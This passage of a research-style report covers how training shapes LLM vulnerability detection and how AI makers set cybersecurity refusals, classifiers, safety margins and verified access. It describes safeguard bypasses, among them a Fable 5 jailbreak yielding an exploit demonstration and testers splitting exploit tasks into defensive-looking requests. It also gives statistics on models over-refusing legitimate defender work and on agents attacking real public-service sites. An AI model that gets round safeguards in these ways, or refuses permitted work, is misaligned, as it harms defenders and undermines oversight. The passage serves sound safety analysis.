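Nie and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training. It did worse than their final method, which trained the model to imitate full analyses and then summaries of them. On Java, which was absent from the training data, F1 was 0.607 with preference training and 0.870 with imitation. The corresponding scores were 0.601 and 0.723 on Python, and 0.631 and 0.737 on C.

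This experiment provides little evidence about whether preference training makes a model report fewer vulnerabilities. To shorten the model's reasoning, the researchers trained it to prefer a shorter correct analysis to a longer one. F1 also doesn't show whether the additional errors were missed bugs or false alarms.

Li, Yu and colleagues compared their method with two others that train on preferences about vulnerability analysis itself, R2Vul and ReVD. With the same small model, R2Vul found 37% of the flaws and wrongly flagged 52% of the repaired functions, so it was more likely to flag a repaired function than a vulnerable one. ReVD found 51% and wrongly flagged 45%. Imitation alone did better than either, finding 47% and wrongly flagging 30%.

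Li, Yu and colleagues blame the way these methods produce their training examples. A larger model writes the analysis after seeing the official description of the flaw, and the smaller model then learns to state facts it has no way of knowing. This is plausible, but the comparison may be unfair to ReVD, because its public code was incomplete and the researchers had to reconstruct part of the method.

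### Training that makes a model flag everything

Training can also push a model in the opposite direction. In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on artificial C and C++ programs and tested it on 2,740 Java programs, of which 1,325 had no vulnerability. The model had to answer immediately, with a yes-or-no verdict and a type of flaw.

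| Training | Recall | Sound programs flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 76% | 0.653 |
| About 3,100 examples | 95% | 87% | 0.688 |
| About 70,700 examples | 100% | 100% | 0.681 |

After the most training, the model flagged every program as vulnerable. Its F1 was still higher than the untrained model's, because just over half of the test programs were vulnerable and perfect recall made up for the false alarms. A developer choosing between the two models by F1 would have picked the trained one, even though it did not distinguish vulnerable programs from safe ones.

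Chen and colleagues think the model memorised names and coding habits from C and C++ as signs of a vulnerability, then saw similar signs throughout the Java code. To test this, they converted the same Java programs to abstract syntax trees, which lay out the grammatical structure of code, and gave them to the model trained on 3,100 examples. False alarms fell from 87% to 58%, and recall fell from 95% to 72%. The model separated vulnerable programs from safe ones slightly better, but it missed more than a quarter of the vulnerabilities.

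The trees are not inherently a better format. An untrained Qwen3-8B flagged almost every sound program when it read trees, and models trained on trees flagged at least 97% of sound programs. Switching formats had a similar effect on Python, where the false alarm rate fell from 86% to 55%. With another model, Llama 3.1-8B, the rate fell only from 98% to 91%.

Memorised patterns can't explain all of training's effects, because the model's results also changed on a test category that was absent from the training data, cookies sent without proper protection. Before training, the model found 8% of these flaws and raised no false alarms. After training on 3,100 examples, it found 97% but also flagged 81% of the sound programs in that category. Chen and colleagues conclude that training had lowered the model's threshold for reporting any kind of flaw.

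The model in this study had no incentive to report that a program had no vulnerability. It learned by imitation, which does not reward an easy answer more often than a hard one, and the test counted any "yes" on a vulnerable program as a detection, even if the model named the wrong type. *VULPO* gave no reward for a vague suspicion. This difference probably partly explains why the two models moved in opposite directions, although the programming languages and prompts also differed.

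### Learning what vulnerable code looks like

A model may do well on a test because vulnerable functions tend to differ from other functions in, for example, length or purpose. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* by training five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets. Both datasets contained the same vulnerable C and C++ functions, but the non-vulnerable functions were repaired versions of these in one dataset and unrelated functions in the other.

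After training on the unrelated functions, Qwen3-8B found 84% of the vulnerabilities and flagged 23% of the sound code when the test also used unrelated functions. But when the test used repaired functions, it flagged 94% of them. It had learned to recognise the kind of function that tends to have a flaw, and fixing the flaw left most of the features it recognised unchanged.

The 94% may be somewhat too high. The model's recall was 97% on the test with repaired functions and 84% on the other, although both tests drew on the same pool of vulnerable functions. The two tests must therefore contain different vulnerable functions. If Huang and colleagues split the datasets separately, the model may have been trained on many of the vulnerable functions in the test with repaired functions, and it would then easily mistake the repaired versions for the originals.

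Huang and colleagues also trained each model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on vulnerable and repaired functions:

| Sound functions used in training | Written reasoning | Recall | Repaired functions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Yes | 28% | 25% |
| Unrelated | No | 97% | 94% |
| Unrelated | Yes | 63% | 60% |
| Repaired | No | 72% | 62% |
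| Repaired | Yes | 49% | 43% |

Recall varies from 28% to 97%, but it is never more than 10 points above the false-alarm rate, so these models differ mostly in their reporting threshold. Written reasoning reduced false alarms from 62% to 43% in the model trained on pairs, but that reduction alone doesn't show that reasoning helps, because recall also fell by 23 points and the gap between the two rates shrank. The gap also shrank in three of the other four models.

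This does not show that reasoning is useless for finding vulnerabilities. GPT-5.4 wrote the example analyses after seeing the correct label and the developer's description of the change, a practice that Li, Yu and colleagues blame for invented facts in R2Vul and ReVD. The trained models often misread the order in which code runs or made up how library functions behave.

Nie and colleagues found a clearer benefit from reasoning. On types of flaw that were absent from training, their model had an F1 score of 0.719 with reasoning and 0.497 without it. On the full Python test, however, it scored higher without reasoning, at 0.797 compared with 0.723.

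The choice of benign examples also matters, because a model that sees only unrelated functions as benign can learn to recognise the general look of vulnerable code. Nie and colleagues used only patched functions as benign examples and found that their model learned shortcuts from the small differences between vulnerable and patched code, often a single added check. Their final training set had 6,382 vulnerable examples and 6,585 benign ones, which included both patched and ordinary functions.

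### How far this applies to frontier models

All of these models are much smaller than the ones companies now use for code review. Li, Yu and colleagues trained only a 4-billion-parameter model because they lacked the computing power for a larger one. Nie and colleagues tried a 32-billion-parameter version, which raised F1 on C and C++ from 0.601 to 0.683 and barely changed it on Java. But they trained it by imitation, so they did not test whether a larger model would also learn to answer "benign" under reinforcement learning.

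The incentive does not depend on model size. But a stronger model is much less likely to collapse into calling everything safe, because it names the right flaw more often, which brings its threshold closer to 50%, and it is more confident about which code is vulnerable.

A partial effect could still occur, and it would be strongest for the flaws a model finds hardest to explain. A model that names the right flaw 90% of the time for one type of vulnerability and 10% for another would learn a reporting threshold of 53% for the first and 91% for the second. Its overall recall might look good even if it failed to report the harder type. Current models often explain flaws incorrectly, and these errors accounted for most of the misses Yang and colleagues counted.

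Frontier developers publish little about how they reward vulnerability findings in training, so outsiders mostly have to judge from the finished models. Training doesn't seem to have stopped those models from reporting vulnerabilities. On curl, for example, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner reported many ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. But a model's reports don't show which vulnerabilities it has learned to leave out.

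Stricter checking could strengthen the incentive to answer "no vulnerability". Suppose a developer rewards a finding only if the model also produces a working attack. This would prevent credit for lucky guesses, but it would also make findings harder to get credit for, while "no vulnerability" would be as easy as before. If the chance of earning the reward on vulnerable code fell from 70% to 35%, the reporting threshold would rise from 59% to 74%. Doubling that reward would bring the threshold back to 59%.

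## How refusals are set for cybersecurity requests

Whether a model refuses a security request depends on its maker's policy rather than on its confidence about the code. The maker sets that policy by weighing the harm an answer could do against the harm of turning away legitimate users.

The arithmetic resembles the reward for abstaining. Suppose that blocking a harmless request costs *B* and letting a harmful one through costs *H*. If the chance that a request is harmful is *q*, blocking is better when

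*q* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If *H* is 999 times *B*, the company should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Near that threshold, it blocks about 999 harmless requests for each harmful one.

A model that finds more real flaws is also more useful to an attacker, which raises *H* and lowers the threshold. Better bug finding therefore gives the maker a reason to have the model refuse more requests, even if the training had nothing to do with refusal. OpenAI describes its approach as "safeguards that rise with capability".

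### From a written policy to a blocked request

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, outline how companies usually build refusals. A company starts with a detailed written policy and derives training examples from it, some written by people and some generated by models. It then uses the examples to train the model to refuse similar requests, a separate safeguard classifier to flag them, or both.

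The company can train the reviewing model to refuse or use a separate classifier, and the choice matters when the model also has to report null results. Training the model to refuse changes the same weights that produce its findings, and the earlier work on combining refusal with abstention found that the order of training can matter. A separate classifier leaves the reviewing model unchanged, and the company can adjust it without retraining that model. But it can stop a review that the model would have done well.

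After the classifier flags a request, the company can return a refusal message or fall back to a weaker model. It can also relax the rules for people whose identity it has verified. Verification gives the company information about the user that the request can't provide.

A gap in the written policy affects all these steps. Linder and colleagues tested a request to search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them and delete the logs. Three frontier models refused the request with one preamble and complied with it when the preamble was different. The researchers, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, conclude that a policy should be based on the requested actions and not the stated purpose, because a malicious user can lie about the purpose.

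### Why code review is hard to place

Judging a request by its content works less well for code review. The owner of a program, who wants to fix its flaws, can send the same files and instructions as an intruder who has stolen the source code and wants to exploit them. A policy based on content can't separate these two users, so the decision to answer or refuse has to depend on whether answering everyone who sends the request does more good than harm.

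Linder and colleagues propose making that judgement explicit by rating each request on five properties. In one of their examples, a user asks a model to scan a private Python codebase for the OWASP Top 10, a public list of the most serious security risks in web applications. They rate the scan's contribution to an attack as minimal, and they rate a version that also fixes the flaws as quite common among legitimate users. The other three entries in the table come from applying their category definitions to the same scan.

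| Property | What it measures | The codebase scan |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would complete | Minimal |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do, assuming bad intent | Depends on what the software controls |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer demonstrates | Moderate, but high for subtle flaws |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Significant, since it covers several kinds of attack |
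| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users make such requests | Quite common |

Small additions to the request change the first rating. If the user asks only for syntax errors and unused imports, the model's contribution to an attack is negligible. If the user asks for the vulnerabilities and an exploit (a working attack) for each, the contribution is "meaningful". If the model must also find vulnerable targets on the internet and run the exploit against them, it carries out nearly the whole attack.

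A company needs a rule to turn the ratings into a decision. The strictest rule that Linder and colleagues illustrate allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. A scan of a small internal tool would pass, but the same scan of a hospital's power-management software might not. A rule also based on contribution could allow both, because a list of flaws is only a small part of an attack.

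The technical complexity of a request is a reason both to refuse it and to help. A subtle flaw takes years of experience to find, so a model that finds it gives more help to an unskilled attacker, but also to a company that can't afford an expert. Refusing the most complex requests would withhold help with the flaws that other tools are most likely to miss.

The framework separates some requests that simpler schemes treat alike. MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, puts a script that starts when a user logs in to Windows in the same category as one that starts when a Cisco Meraki network device boots. Linder and colleagues rate a request for the Windows script as less risky, simpler and more common, so a company could allow it and refuse a request for the Meraki script.

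Applying the ratings at scale would require a program to assign them, and experts don't always agree on the ratings it should learn. They disagreed, for example, on whether extracting data from a Windows password database takes one to three years of experience or three to ten. Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework rates one request at a time, so an attacker can split a job into pieces that each look harmless.

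For agents, refusal rules also have to cover what the model does to other people's systems. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* sets criteria for when an agent should refuse, defines categories of tasks that warrant refusal, and tests agents under benign and adversarial conditions. In its web-based scenarios, six of eight frontier models never refused to identify vulnerabilities in real systems. Probing a live website is riskier than reading source code because the site's owner may not have agreed to the test. The result also suggests that many models' own refusals are too weak to enforce a strict policy, which may be one reason developers add classifiers.

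### How Anthropic classed vulnerability finding

In July 2026 Anthropic published the policy behind the classifiers on its Fable 5 model. The policy has four classes, two of them for "dual use" work, which can help both attackers and defenders.

| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block |
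| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, though some blocks still occur |

Vulnerability finding appears in two classes, and the flaw determines which one applies. A request to review a file reads the same whether the file contains an obvious flaw, one that only the best model could find, or none. The classifier can't distinguish these cases until the model has done at least some of the work.

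The classifiers also screen the model's output, so they could in principle stop an answer once it begins to describe a difficult flaw. Such a block would depend on what the code contains, unlike a block based only on the request. It would also withhold the findings for which the user most needs a stronger model.

The boundary moves as other models improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used Java logging library that became public in December 2021. Tricking a model into finding it just before then would have been a serious breach of the safeguards. Today the same output would give an attacker nothing new, because every scanner detects the flaw.

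### Two-stage screening and the safety margin

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a screening process with two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers that it computes while processing text, and passes on anything that appears related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines that traffic, and its verdict, combined with the probe's, determines whether to block the conversation. Fable 5 used the same two stages, as SC Media reported when that model launched.

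To train the classifiers, Anthropic began with exchanges that broke the policy and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that most concerned it. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. Anthropic then repeatedly added attacks generated by its automated testing systems. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible. A repository-wide code review is also a long agent task, so the training data needs many harmless examples of that kind to keep the classifier from flagging tasks because they are long.

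Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably benign. It calls this range of requests the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In effect, the company accepts some over-refusal to reduce the chance of letting a harmful request through.

An invented example shows how quickly the cost can grow. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 security requests are harmful.

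| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 1,998 of 99,900 (2%) | 14,985 of 99,900 (15%) |

The wide margin stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about 13,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 1,400 harmless requests for each harmful one. That is worthwhile only if letting one harmful request through is more than about 1,400 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. A better classifier could avoid blocking many of these harmless requests.

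The margin also partly protects against jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets slightly past the classifier may unlock only work that was probably harmless. Anthropic says the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June were of this kind.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and researchers at Amazon then found a way to make it identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

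Anthropic found in its tests that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. The bypass gave attackers little or nothing new, but it had taken the product offline for more than two weeks. Such an outage gives a company a strong reason, regardless of the actual danger, to prefer blocking some benign requests.

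### What users lose through fallback

When the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The Fable 5.1 system card concludes that Fable performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers consistently flagged the capability tests.

Opus 4.8 averaged about 5 out of 16 on a test of writing exploits, compared with nearly 10 for Mythos Preview, according to CyberScoop. For code review, how many flaws a model misses matters more, and the gap there may be smaller. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 fully took control of 17 target programs and Opus 5 of only 4, but the two models found a vulnerability in nearly the same share of trials (78.7% and 79.4%, respectively).

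A later test did show a difference in finding flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 without safeguards rediscovered 81.3%. Neither comparison includes Opus 4.8, which is older than the Opus models they tested, so the drop in detection from falling back to it could be larger. A report of no vulnerabilities from the fallback model therefore deserves less trust than one from the model the user chose.

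### Whether anyone may look for flaws in source code

Fable 5.1, released in September, has a simpler rule. Its system card states the model will allow vulnerability discovery in source code "at all access levels", including general availability. The model still blocks searching for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software.

A classifier can apply this rule by checking whether the user supplies source code or a binary. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and that attackers often have only the binary. The rule will sometimes be wrong in both directions, because an attacker can read any open-source program and a hospital may want to check a commercial program without having its source code.

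External testing gives some evidence that the permission works. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 24 scenarios, each with one code file containing a known vulnerability. The attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrate them, both of which the policy permits, but it obtained no working exploits.

Allowing defensive work leaves an opening for people who split an attack into smaller requests. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce exploits and reported 11 possible successes. In ten of them, the testers divided the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with help from a less capable model. In this test, splitting the task was slow and took a lot of manual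 work.

Classifiers can still block a request that the policy permits. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5, and it expected the classifiers to keep blocking some benign uses. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still stated that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". The two statements are compatible if "cyber work" mainly means penetration testing and exploits, but a developer reading the second could reasonably think that code review was off limits.

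Fable 5.2 followed in November. It still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation and falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. Pogorelec reports that in early testing it produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, while Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. If Anthropic is right, most of the blocks that disappeared had provided very little protection. The drop in blocks also makes it unlikely that Anthropic withdrew the permission to review source code.

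The classifiers appear to cause far more refusals than the model does. In Anthropic's general tests of sensitive but harmless requests, run without the additional safeguards, Fable 5.1 refused none of the requests through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai. These tests cover 16 policy areas and don't measure code review specifically, but they suggest that a developer who wants fewer refusals on Fable should start with the classifiers rather than retrain the model.

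Organisations that need more can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which has three access levels with fewer blocks. Verified users can get Mythos, the same underlying model as Fable with looser safeguards. Any Claude Enterprise customer can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the program, through Claude Security, a product that scans code and tracks whether the findings have been fixed. The product limits what customers can do with the model, so Anthropic can rely less on knowing who they are.

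### OpenAI's partial answers and access levels

Since 2025, OpenAI has trained models to give what it calls safe completions. Earlier training mostly taught models which requests to answer and which to decline. In safe-completion training, OpenAI judges the answer itself, so the model can help with the safe part of a request and leave out the rest. Linder and colleagues suggest that a refusal policy could include such partial answers, which reduce the risk while keeping some of the value.

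Code review suits this approach because a model can report a vulnerability without writing an exploit for it. For the array function in the first section, the model could report the missing check and supply the repair. It would need to tell the user what it had left out. A partial answer that silently drops a finding is worse than a refusal, since the user may think the review is complete.

OpenAI also varies the rules by user. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced this scheme in February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity on a website, and companies could request access for a whole team, as OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains. At that stage the automated checks applied to accounts, so a user whose account they flagged could lose access to the model until joining the scheme. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, so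 that a mistake would affect only one piece of work.

Some verified users also got a different model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which is less likely to refuse legitimate security work and helps with reverse engineering of binaries, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Anthropic blocks general users from searching for flaws in binaries, so the two companies set similar limits on work with binaries and make exceptions through verified access. OpenAI illustrated the difference between access levels for GPT-5.5 with a request to write a demonstration exploit for a published flaw, so that a defender could confirm that a fix works.

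The rules became stricter with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates it as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI combines refusals trained into the model, separate classifiers, and later analysis of misuse. For Astra, it put more effort into the trained refusals. On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

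OpenAI gives accounts it considers higher risk a model that refuses a broader range of requests, so two people could submit the same code and get different answers. The public model also refuses to write demonstration exploits, according to the security vendor MindFort. Verified defenders can apply for broader access through a programme called Daybreak.

Another safeguard can interrupt a review even if the request is acceptable. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its authority, and can pause the task. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. OpenAI warns that this can affect legitimate long-running agents, and scanning a large repository takes a long time. If a scan is interrupted, the scanning software should report that the search was incomplete, even if the list of findings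 is empty.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has the same "Critical" rating as GPT-6 Astra, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The reasons for restricting GPT-6 Astra therefore also apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, though the exact boundary may differ.

### Removing knowledge instead of refusing

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, instead removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

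Moonshot later published the model's weights, so anyone can run it on their own computers. Outside classifiers and identity checks then offer little protection, because a user can leave them out. Knowledge the model never acquired is harder to add, although someone with enough data and computing power could train it in.

The effect was modest, since the model still passed about four-fifths of the test. Much of the skill probably comes from understanding code in general, which no developer would want to remove. The change looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

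A hacking test doesn't show how many flaws a model would find in a code review. A model can find some flaws, such as a missing bounds check, if it understands what the program should do. Finding others requires knowing how attackers combine harmless-looking steps. A model without that knowledge might miss more of them, or might find the bug and misjudge whether anyone could exploit it. Models with that knowledge already often misjudge whether a bug is exploitable, as the reports to curl show.

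If removing data does reduce recall, users will find the loss harder to notice than a refusal, because the model will report that it found nothing when it doesn't recognise a flaw. Verified defenders also can't get the missing skill by applying for access. Developers who remove data should compare recall on patched pairs before and after the removal, with separate results for flaws that depend on knowledge of attacks.

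### Why makers accept false blocks

The makers' main argument is that a blocked developer loses some time or gets a weaker model's answer, while a single successful attack can affect thousands of organisations. Linder and colleagues note that a small share of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, so even rare failures to block can be very damaging.

The realistic alternative to a crude safeguard may also be not releasing the model. Anthropic makes this case for Fable 5's biology classifier, which began very broad, arguing that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applies similar reasoning to individual users. He estimated that the safeguards sent about 5% of ordinary queries to Opus, and argued that a user who rejected this arrangement would get Opus for every query.

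That argument is convincing for someone who uses Fable mainly for work other than security. The safeguards may block a much larger share of a security reviewer's requests, and Anthropic acknowledges that many users found them too broad. For that reviewer, Fable could cost more than Opus and give the same answers.

The unequal-harm argument is much stronger for exploits than for code review. Blocking a review prevents harm only if the attacker can't get the same finding elsewhere, and Anthropic's tests showed that several other models could find the flaws in the Amazon report. Anthropic also accepts the security community's long-held view that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. Its decision to let all Fable users request source-code reviews fits that view. The hardest case is a flaw that only the newest model can find, because an attacker would gain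 the most from it and the owner has no other way to learn about it.

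## How often models refuse legitimate security work, and whether a refusal can pass for a clean result

The most detailed count of refused security work comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests that the students sent to language models. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%.

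The refusal rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system (making its settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The refusal rate also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open model Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Each request seems to have gone to only one model, so part of the difference may come from what the students asked each model.

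### Security words and claims of authorization

Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of 11 security-sensitive words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of all other requests, a 2.72-fold difference. Campbell and colleagues sorted existing requests by wording and did not write matched versions, so the requests with these words may also have asked for riskier things, although the researchers call the two groups "semantically equivalent".

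The words explain only a small part of the refusals. The percentages imply that about 120 requests contained one of them, and that roughly 250 of the 291 refusals were for requests that did not. Campbell and colleagues also trained programs to predict refusals. A program that used the meaning of the whole request scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. One that used only the listed words and claims of authorization scored 0.57. The models apparently reacted to a general resemblance to harmful requests, which defenders can't avoid by changing a word or two.

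Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, for example by writing that they were on the "blue team" (the defenders), and 11.6% of requests without such a statement. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statements and resent the requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that a claim of authorization marks a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to treat such claims as suspect because attackers often make them.

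That second explanation would make the behaviour partly reasonable, since a model can't check the claim. The evidence for the effect is also limited. Only about 135 requests mentioned authorization, so the drop to 13.7% amounts to about 11 refusals. Models can respond differently to the same request, and the paper does not report how many refusals would have disappeared if the researchers had resent the requests unchanged. The highest rate in the paper, 50% for requests with both a security word and a claim of authorization, is based on about ten requests.

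### How much the competition shows about code review

None of the eight task categories was code review. "Vulnerability assessment" covered requests that mentioned words such as "vulnerability", "exploit" or "security scan". These requests could as easily concern a network or a published flaw as source code. The paper gives no counts for each task, so the share of requests that involved finding bugs is unknown. The rates could also be based on very few requests. A rate of 43.8% could mean 7 refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160.

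A program counted answers as refusals if they contained certain phrases. These included "I can't help", but also "potentially malicious", which is a valid answer to a question about a suspicious file. The 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis may therefore be too high.

Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and classed 35% as refusals, while the program had flagged 50%. They conclude that their published rates are upper limits. But the program flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so flagged answers must have been overrepresented in the sample. The reported 80% agreement implies that about 65 of the 100 flagged answers were refusals and that the program missed about 5 refusals among the other 100. If the same error rates hold for the full set, about 190 of its 291 flagged answers were refusals and the program missed about 105 others. The refusal rate would still be close to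 12%, but the count of missed refusals is very uncertain because it depends on five answers.

The search for set phrases also misses vague answers that contain no apology or warning. Campbell and colleagues meant to count such "degraded assistance" as refusal, and their 12.2% combines it with open refusals. The company blog post about the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), instead calls the 12.2% "outright refusal" and says the rate would be higher if degraded answers were included. Neither description shows how often a model quietly gave less help than it could have.

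Some of the refusals may also have followed the makers' policies. One student, who wanted to train competitors, asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network. The purpose was legitimate, but a maker could reasonably decide not to provide such a tool to everyone. The study therefore measures refusals of legitimate users, not all of which are over-refusals.

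All three models are from 2024, and developers have since changed their models and the safeguards around them. The study shows that a model can refuse many legitimate security requests, but its refusal rates are a poor guide to how often models refuse code reviews in late 2026.

### The complaints about Fable 5

Complaints about refusals grew when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, had read the Amazon researchers' report that led to the export controls. She describes their test in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones, and it refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues".

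Code reviewers need a model to accept this request more than any other, but the refusal was not clearly a mistake under Anthropic's rules. Its July policy classed even the search for flaws that other models can find as low-risk dual use, and the classifiers block much of that category. Moussouris is really objecting to the policy. She argues that finding, fixing and testing flaws is the most valuable defensive use of AI, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence.

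The new classifier Anthropic introduced in July made the blocks more frequent. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that routine coding and debugging requests now fell back to Opus 4.8, and that most of the organisations that need help would never qualify for Mythos. She has a professional interest because her company sells help with managing vulnerabilities, but Anthropic had itself acknowledged this drawback.

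Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### Why a small share of sessions can be most of a reviewer's work

At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers every kind of user and includes blocks for biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. It also predates the stricter July classifier.

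An invented example shows how little the average says about security reviewers. Suppose that 3,000 of 100,000 sessions are security reviews.

| | Sessions | Share flagged | Sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security reviews | 3,000 | 60% | 1,800 |
| Everything else | 97,000 | 1% | 970 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2.8% | 2,770 |

The maker could truthfully report that its safeguards trigger in under 3% of sessions even if most security reviews ran into them. If security reviews make up less than 5% of all sessions, the safeguards could block every review and still trigger in under 5% of sessions overall. The share of security reviews blocked on Fable 5 is unknown, but it was probably high. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says Fable 5 made the model widely available "while blocking dual-use cyber work".

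Long sessions make the problem worse. If the classifiers wrongly flag 2% of a reviewer's requests, independently of one another, a session of 50 requests has a 64% chance of at least one block. A block can also affect later requests, because a conversation stays on Opus 4.8 after a switch until the user changes it back, according to Anthropic's instructions, which the analyst firm Constellation Research quotes. If the user in this example never switches back, Opus would answer about 19 of the 50 requests on average, although the classifiers would have flagged an average of only one.

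Later releases reduced the number of blocks. Axios reports that some users of Fable 5.1 would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and Pogorelec reported a similar reduction from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. If both reductions apply to the same user, 100 blocks with Fable 5 would fall to about 16 with Fable 5.2. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also began to permit searches for flaws in source code. That change may matter more to reviewers than either reduction, since neither percentage measures blocks on permitted code reviews.

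Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* recommends that companies measure this for their own work by recording how often requests fall back. It also suggests deliberately sending security work to Opus 4.8 instead of waiting for a mid-task switch. The weaker model then does the whole review, but the user knows which model did it.

### Agents that refuse harmless tests and accept harmful ones

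Other research found that models refuse too little. The June 2026 study *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* asked agents to attack 20 vulnerable web pages, five times each. In one test, the pages were bare practice examples that appeared under the addresses of real websites but ran on the researchers' own computer, so attacking them could harm nobody. In another test, the researchers set realistic pages inside the real websites of services such as government, healthcare, power and transport, which they argue agents should always refuse to attack.

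| Model | Refused, harmless practice pages | Refused, pages inside real public-service sites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less |

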